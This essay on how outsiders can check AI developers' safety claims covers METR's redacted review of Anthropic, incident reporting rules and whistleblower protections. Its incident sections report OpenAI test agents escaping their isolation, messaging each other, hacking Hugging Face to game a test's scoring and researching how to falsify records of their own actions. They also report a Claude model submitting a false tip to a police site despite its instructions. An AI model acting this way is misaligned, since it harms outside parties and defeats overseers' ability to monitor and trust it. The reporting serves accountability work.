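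In one of its most worrying findings, METR identified no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress. If that is right, AI that speeds up research could lead to better AI, which would speed up research further. Researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but they saw "signs of life". METR's finding about bottlenecks depends on details that Anthropic redacted, so readers can't judge whether METR overlooked one.

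Readers might have disagreed with METR if they had seen the redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Readers are therefore trusting METR's judgement as well as its honesty in reporting what it saw.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to stop other developers from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said they protected commercially sensitive details. Disclosure could plausibly harm safety, since careless developers could also use the information to speed up their research. But the same argument could justify removing almost any strong evidence about acceleration, because evidence of how a company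 doubled its pace may also help a competitor do so. METR reported Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it. It said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", and noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

In October METR had reviewed another chapter of the same risk report, on models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. The reviewers had read only the internal risk report, while the team studying acceleration had seen extensive internal data. When an assessor sees more, a company may want to hide more, for good reasons or bad ones. Many redactions are therefore weak evidence of bad faith, and a report may have none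 only because the assessor saw little.

Public evidence helped METR reach a conclusion in an earlier case. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing response as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in any key field. In November, by contrast, much of the evidence that might have settled the question was inside Anthropic.

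### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for METR's full report and the reasons for the redactions. Anthropic refused on 4 December in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the information was too sensitive to share with the committee. White accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The letter also mentioned the voluntary steps the company had begun to take, which by then included delaying its next training run.

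Anthropic's acceptance of METR's figure is hard to interpret and doesn't do much to reassure an outsider, because the company had reasons to want both a high figure and a low one. It had planned to sell shares to the public in late November, and investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast. The same news might worry a regulator.

Refusing to send trade secrets to a committee of politicians is defensible, but White offered no alternative, such as letting one technical adviser read the report at Anthropic's office under a duty of confidentiality. The letter praised the company's work with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, but did not propose that the institute read the report either.

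### What readers can check for themselves

The table shows what a reader must take on trust for each of the main findings.

| Finding | Can a reader check it alone? | Who the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| In August Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below 2 | Yes, by reading the public report | Nobody |
| Released models have improved on public benchmarks | Yes, by running the tests again | Nobody |
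| Anthropic's index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Only for released models | Anthropic for the other scores, METR for the analysis |
| The private report called a factor above 2 plausible | No | METR |
| Growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration | No | METR's judgement and Anthropic's records |
| The overall pace has about doubled, with about 80% of the increase due to AI | No | METR's judgement, based partly on removed evidence |
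| No bottleneck is holding back progress | No | METR's judgement, based partly on removed evidence |
| The records METR received were accurate and complete | No | Anthropic |
| The redactions removed only information that could help competitors | No | Anthropic |

METR gave outsiders an independent interpretation of Anthropic's data, but it didn't take its own measurements. Anthropic would have found it hard to forge eleven weeks of consistent records and get its staff to tell matching stories, but much easier to leave something out. METR also agreed to keep the evidence secret, which makes its own mistakes harder to find, however honest it is.

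### A second reader

A government body could read the unredacted assessment and report whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether Anthropic removed anything merely because it was embarrassing, neither of which the public can check. It should write down its own estimate before seeing METR's, since people tend to drift towards a number they have already heard. If its estimate were 1.3, the public would learn that the evidence allows very different answers, without learning any of Anthropic's secrets.

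The reader's legal powers would greatly affect what they could check. An invited reader who sees the same file as METR can check METR's reasoning but can't tell whether the file is complete. An official who can demand documents could look for anything Anthropic left out and revive the abandoned check on computing power. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena the company. However, each additional reader makes a leak more likely, so a small technical agency with secure premises would suit this job better than a legislature. The public would still have to trust the agency, but a mistake or a cover-up would have to get past two organisations instead of one.

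### Published measurements

A developer could instead publish a few numbers regularly without explaining how it achieved them. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

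To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text one word at a time and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. (Models really work with tokens, which are often parts of words.) For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Lower perplexity means better prediction. If the model gives every correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2.

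Perplexity has some advantages as a public measure. It needs no human graders, and outsiders can learn little from a single number about how a company trained its model. A regulator could write new passages after training had finished, so the model couldn't have seen them. With regular results on comparable texts, outsiders could see whether prediction was improving faster than it used to.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to work with others on the idea. But Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limits based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text, so a developer near its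 limit could keep producing more dangerous models with little change in their perplexity.

These objections are serious if governments or companies use perplexity as a limit, but they matter less if it is one of several published measures and nobody is penalised for a particular score. In either case, outsiders have to trust the company's figures until someone else tests the same model. The figures also can't show how much of an improvement came from AI, which is the question METR most needed interviews and internal records to answer.

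### Cryptographic proof

A company can report a good score without proving which model produced it. Anthropic's FlashProve gives cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer. In a typical scheme of this kind, the company publishes a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if the weights did. It then supplies a mathematical proof with each answer, so that anyone can check, without seeing the weights, that the fingerprinted model produced that answer to that question.

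Such proofs could have strengthened the evidence on unreleased models, which METR did not test itself. METR could have sent new questions and checked that the answers came from the model Anthropic named. If Anthropic had also published a fingerprint of each new model when it gave staff access, outsiders could later have confirmed that the model existed by that date, though it might have existed for months before.

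The proof covers only the calculation. The model might have seen the test questions during training. The company might have run the test 100 times and submitted its best result, unless the rules fixed the number of attempts and how the model made its random choices. The company might also have a more capable model whose fingerprint it never published. Even a perfect proof that a model gave a particular answer would not show whether AI or newly hired researchers had made the model better.

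## Reporting incidents

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something nobody had authorised. An incident report describes what a model did, whether the safeguards stopped it, and how long the company took to notice, whereas risk reports and test scores mostly describe what a developer expects of its models. In the weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

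### What a useful report contains

A useful incident report covers what happened, who was affected, when the company found out, when it told the people affected, what caused the incident, and what the company has changed since. Companies are most likely to leave out the two dates. The delay before discovery shows how well the company watches its models, and the delay between discovery and notice shows how readily it shares bad news. The report should include the company's own part in the cause, since "the model ignored its instructions" doesn't explain why nothing stopped it. It should also describe the changes specifically enough for someone to check them later.

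Independent records can fill some gaps. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Hugging Face attack, *インシデント 1604* (2026), lists who built the system, who ran it and whom it allegedly harmed. The database's editors inferred the date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's public statement, and OpenAI's report later gave the same date for the first serious breach. But the editors rely on public information, so they can't record an incident that nobody has revealed.

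### Admissions and silence

When a company admits that its model broke into someone else's computers, that is good evidence that at least that much happened, because hardly any company would invent such a story. A claim that its models are safe is weaker evidence, since a careless company can make it as easily as a careful one. But an admission doesn't prove that the company is careful or that it has told the whole story, and the parts that flatter the company, such as a statement that the harm was minor, still warrant scepticism.

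A company that reports no incidents may have had none, missed one, or hidden one. In an invented example, 50 of 100 companies have an incident in a given year, 20 of those notice it, and 10 of the 20 disclose it. Of the 90 silent companies, 40 had an incident, or 44%, which is only slightly below the 50% for all companies. If companies noticed 90% of their incidents and disclosed 90% of those, only about 16% of the silent ones would have had an incident. Silence is therefore reassuring only when a company is known to search thoroughly for incidents and report what it finds.

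Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and Anthropic's experience shows how easily they can miss one. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organisations had noticed before Anthropic told them. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, but the search missed a set of them. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic found that set, which contained a fourth break-in, from January, that it hadn't known about for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as serious.

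### What the law requires

Three sets of rules require frontier developers to report some incidents to a government.

| Rule | Deadline | What counts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Death or injury caused by loss of control or by theft of or tampering with a model's weights; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
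| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Largely follows California's list | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The events listed under the deadlines | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

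California defines "catastrophic" harm narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that breaks into a company and steals data without hurting anyone would normally fall outside the law. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

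The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines and asks for the chain of events, an analysis of the cause and any related pattern of near misses. Signatories must update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days.

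None of these rules guarantees that the public will see a report. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without company names, but the first isn't due until January 2027. During the law's first year, outsiders therefore had no regular official count of the reports developers had filed.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

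In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Copies of the models, working as agents on separate tasks, were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet. They found ways to communicate with each other and get online, and then broke into Hugging Face to try to pass the test.

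The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August and its accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
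| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and begin repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion by an AI agent system |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
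| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR publishes an outside review |

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it understood what had happened, and told the public the next day. But that was nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents escaping their restrictions. Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible, according to The Decoder.

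The first disclosure by OpenAI (2026) was prompt but incomplete. Its headline, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", presented an attacker and its victim as partners. It said OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, but gave no date and didn't mention the earlier alerts. The Record noted that it also left out what data the agents had accessed, how long they had been inside and which software they had exploited. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail, and OpenAI indicated that a technical report would follow. On 28 July, OpenAI identified the software and added that the models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services.

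The August report was far more candid. It included the alerts from June and early July, and conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI said that the leaders handling the July outage hadn't known how significant the agents' messages were. The company was still reviewing how that happened, so the report explains the models' behaviour better than the company's.

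### What the outside review could check

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research conducted the outside review. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, partly because they had questioned how the company selected the data and noted that it was incomplete. They eventually worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

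The review improved the public explanation of the cause. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had already worked out the correct answers by cheating, but believed an automated scorer would disqualify them for it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. The difference in motive matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped models that already had them.

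The review did not cover how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered, and METR could not examine the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, the company's investigation or its planned repairs. Readers therefore depend mainly on OpenAI to learn what it knew in May and June. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it had been retained to help OpenAI's lawyers. METR took no cash, as usual, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. Before publishing the review, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reported.

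It's unclear whether California law required OpenAI to report the attack, since nobody was physically hurt, but the clause on deception might apply. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A regulator would still have to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's five-day deadline fits a cyberattack much better, although it is debatable how far EU law applies to the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI used it only for internal research.

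### Anthropic and the Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers less serious behaviour. Claude had run commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact".

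In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description. The model's instructions had banned purchases, logins and destructive submissions but, according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), "did not rule out form submissions".

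| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the false tip |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report, and the police criticise the delay |

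The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Going by these dates, the delay was 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to tell the police, so detection was the bigger failure. The nine days are still hard to defend, even if Anthropic had many agencies to contact, because a detective could have been following a false lead in the meantime.

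Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. No detective received it, but Anthropic's safeguards were not the reason. "Minimal impact" accurately describes the outcome but gives little indication of how badly the test could have gone. The state laws have the same weakness. A false tip that injured nobody would almost certainly not be reportable in California, so a regulator relying on mandatory reports might never learn of it.

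### Scoring the disclosures

The table gives separate scores for OpenAI's disclosures of 21 July and 26 August because much changed between them. For Anthropic, it includes dates that the police and the press made public.

| Item | OpenAI, July | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Partial: no account of the data taken or the length of access | Full | Partial: withholds some detail to protect the sites |
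| Who was affected | Partial: names only Hugging Face | Mostly full: one other service stays anonymous | Partial: names no organisations |
| When the company found out | Missing | Full, including alerts it misread | Partial: known for the police tip |
| When it told those affected | Missing | Full for Hugging Face | Partial: known for the police |
| Cause | Partial: the models' fixation on the test | Partial: still reviewing why staff missed the signs | Mostly full: the models' habit of working around obstacles, and a gap in the instructions |
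| What changed | Full, though in general terms | Full: a detailed plan for security, monitoring, training and incident response | Full: altered training, and no live internet in internal tests until monitoring is proven |

OpenAI's August report is the most complete of the three, but it took five weeks. A first notice can reasonably have gaps if the company says what is missing and when it will provide the rest. Anthropic had good reason not to name the organisations, because some had asked it not to and their sites might still have had flaws. But it could have published the dates of discovery and notice for every case without identifying anyone.

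These scores measure completeness, not accuracy. Outsiders can check some of what OpenAI wrote against Hugging Face's account, but they have much less to compare with Anthropic's report, apart from what the Philadelphia police said.

### The price of an admission

On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint argues that OpenAI broke state law by failing to control hundreds of agents that it knew were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The group wants a court order to prevent a repeat. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The alerts that OpenAI described in August are the kind of evidence a plaintiff would want, whether or not this complaint relies on them. In October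 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, in an inquiry that reportedly covers safety incidents.

The suit and the subpoenas don't prove that authorities punish candour. The group sued over an attack that Hugging Face had already made public, and the federal inquiry began in the summer, before the companies had made many of their disclosures. Candour also brought OpenAI some goodwill. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation. A company lawyer could still conclude from these events that shorter reports are safer.

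A company that thinks only of its own interests will disclose if

cost of disclosing < chance of exposure × cost of being exposed.

If disclosure would do a company 10 units of harm and exposure would do 50, the company should disclose when it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20%. OpenAI's chance of exposure was high in July because Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so even a cynical company would probably have come forward. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, because the police in Philadelphia didn't know that an AI had written the tip. Its admission is therefore better evidence of willingness to report, even though its report is less complete. For the same reason, OpenAI deserves more credit for its August report than for its July disclosure, since Hugging Face couldn't have known about the alerts OpenAI had misread.

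The pressure to stay quiet also affects outside reviewers. METR wrote that while drafting and negotiating redactions, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this influenced some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions.

### What aviation does differently

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction about altitude and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting system in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them,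 took over collecting the reports in 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send NASA an account of a mistake or near miss. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards, warns those who can fix them and adds the report to a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. With the same exceptions, it normally waives the penalty for a violation it learns of some other way if the person reported it within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person had no other in the previous five years.

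Removing names from incident reports would work less well for AI than for aviation. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but only a handful of companies could have lost control of a highly capable unreleased model in a given month, so competitors could often guess which one it was. The aviation system also protects individuals, while the party with the most to lose from an AI incident report is usually the company.

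The FAA's separate programme for companies is a closer model. An airline that discovers it has accidentally broken a rule can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA promptly, before the agency learns of the violation, stops the violation, and makes a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. An AI regulator could offer similar terms for near misses, such as an agent that escapes its test environment but doesn't reach anyone else's systems. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have suited such a scheme. If OpenAI had been able to report it without fear of a penalty, and a specialist had asked why the test was still running, the attack two weeks later might not have happened.

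That protection should not cover harm to others. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test, and a company that could escape all liability by confessing would have less reason to prevent the next attack. Under US aviation law, victims of a crash can sue the airline, but they can't use the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates crashes, as evidence in a suit for damages. A similar compromise for AI would let investigators be blunt about the cause without deciding the lawsuit, and METR would have less reason to worry about who might read its report.

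## Protecting employees who raise concerns

Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face, when outsiders had no way to see the problem. Employees matter to a company's credibility partly because the company has to convince them too. A developer that can't convince its own safety researchers may lose them to a competitor or read their criticism in the press. Many employees can also see the records behind a risk report, which outside readers can't, so a company that publishes a false claim is relying on all of those employees to keep quiet.

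Suppose ten employees know that a claim is false, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it to someone who will act. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, that falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Silence from staff is therefore decent evidence for a company's claims only if staff can speak safely. Fear is more damaging than these figures suggest, because real employees don't decide independently. All ten may have watched what happened to the last person who spoke up.

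### The exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused anyway, and said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

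Few former employees criticised OpenAI, and before that report outsiders couldn't tell whether the rest were satisfied or had signed agreements not to criticise it. Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, which ban criticism, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

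On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI involve nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. A company could grant the other requests without giving up any secrets, but this last one is the hardest to accept because each employee would judge when the other routes had failed.

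### Telling a real protection from an empty one

| Measure | A sound version | Signs of an empty one |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reporting channel | Accepts anonymous reports; someone outside the reporter's chain of command investigates and replies by a set date | Reports go to the manager whose project they criticise, and reporters never learn the outcome |
| Route to the board | Staff can write directly to independent directors, who see every serious report | Executives decide which reports the directors see |
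| Published whistleblowing policy | States who is protected, for which concerns and in speaking to whom; the company publishes yearly figures on reports and outcomes | Praises openness but names no procedure |
| Exit and severance contracts | Allow criticism, leave earned equity alone and let people disclose the terms | Forbid people to mention the contract |
| Legal protection | Covers contractors and former staff, and dangers that break no law; offers reinstatement and damages | Covers a few job titles or only illegal acts |
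| Private interviews with outside assessors | The assessor chooses whom to interview; no manager attends or learns who said what | The company chooses the employees or has to approve each conversation |

Contracts and policies are the easiest of these for an outsider to check. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The same month, Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. It also said that people who had signed a non-disparagement clause could disclose that it exists, so an outsider can ask a former employee whether they signed one.

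A good policy may still go unused. If a developer with thousands of staff said that nobody had used its channel all year, employees most likely didn't know about it or didn't trust it. The number of reports that led to a change would be more informative than the policy's wording.

Interviews let employees inform the public without becoming public figures. But OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research limits whom Apollo can talk to freely and what it can repeat, so an engineer with a concern would have good reason to hesitate before raising it.

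### Two kinds of warning in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

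Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon also gave up his equity to leave. That is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show that he was right. It would count against Anthropic only if the company had made him choose between his equity and his freedom to speak. His colleagues' public agreement is modest evidence that Anthropic's staff felt able to criticise the company. But his warning was mostly about the direction of the whole industry, which outsiders could already debate, and it gave them few new facts to check.

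Three weeks later the New York Times described a much more specific warning at OpenAI. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) reproduced the opening of the story and called for OpenAI to replace its management.

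The newspaper had seen the messages, so the employees almost certainly gave the warning. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word. It is also unclear whether the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the attack. Executives at a fast-growing company probably receive many warnings, and the ones that come true are easy to pick out later. But the reported reply was poor even without hindsight, because it gave a release date in response to a question about safety.

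OpenAI employees also told the newspaper that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, includes this detail and also describes independent researchers who found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages and who said OpenAI at first dismissed them. When the executives who receive a warning are also responsible for the schedule, staff need a way to reach someone who isn't. A director who had seen the two emails could at least have asked why the tests were going ahead.

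### What California's law protects

SB 53 has given some employees of frontier developers specific protection since January 2026. A developer may not punish them for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one.

| | Protected | Outside these protections |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Most other employees; contractors |
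| Who receives the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues in similar roles with authority to investigate or fix the problem | Journalists, the public and outside assessors |
| What the report is about | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Smaller dangers, and broken promises that the law doesn't cover |

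Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be mistaken. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the reporter every month, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These duties cover much of what a sound internal channel needs.

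SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic harm also applies to employees' warnings, so someone who correctly predicted that badly monitored agents would break into another company and steal data might not be protected. The two OpenAI employees would have had a stronger case if they had reason to think the tests broke the company's published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A separate California law protects employees in any job who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior, but it doesn't protect someone who reports conduct that is dangerous but legal.

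The EU's whistleblower directive is broader in that it can protect a person who goes public about a breach of EU law if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, is the federal proposal that addresses this gap most directly. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell a federal agency, Congress or a superior about serious dangers to public safety, even if no law had been broken. Employees could not sign these rights away, and victims of retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Like SB 53, the bill would not protect reports to journalists or private assessors.

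Coxon's resignation increased the pressure on Congress, but lawmakers focused more on the technology than on the people who warn about it. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that lawmakers were calling for new rules on AI. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), three senators who had disagreed about AI backed the same safety bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Protecting whistleblowers is a much smaller step than a pause, and legislators could do it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

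### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, as Sinkewicz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and had co-written the 2020 report that urged AI developers to make verifiable claims.

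OpenAI explained the dismissals in general terms. It wrote of the dismissed employees that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026), and added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also described a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not publicly connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

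The researchers gave a more detailed account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed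 sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking a story about Astra to The Information, a technology news site. They wrote that colleagues were repeating a rumour about a shared board memo, but that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

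Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. The three different explanations could mean that OpenAI found three separate breaches, or that it wanted the researchers gone and looked for reasons. If Wang's account is complete, dismissal looks harsh, but OpenAI says there was more to it. SB 53 probably wouldn't help Korbak much even if he had been warning METR of a catastrophe, because METR is not on the law's list of protected recipients.

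The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR in November. The researchers also feared that assessors would get much narrower access, and the November agreements did fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised.

### Confidentiality and fear

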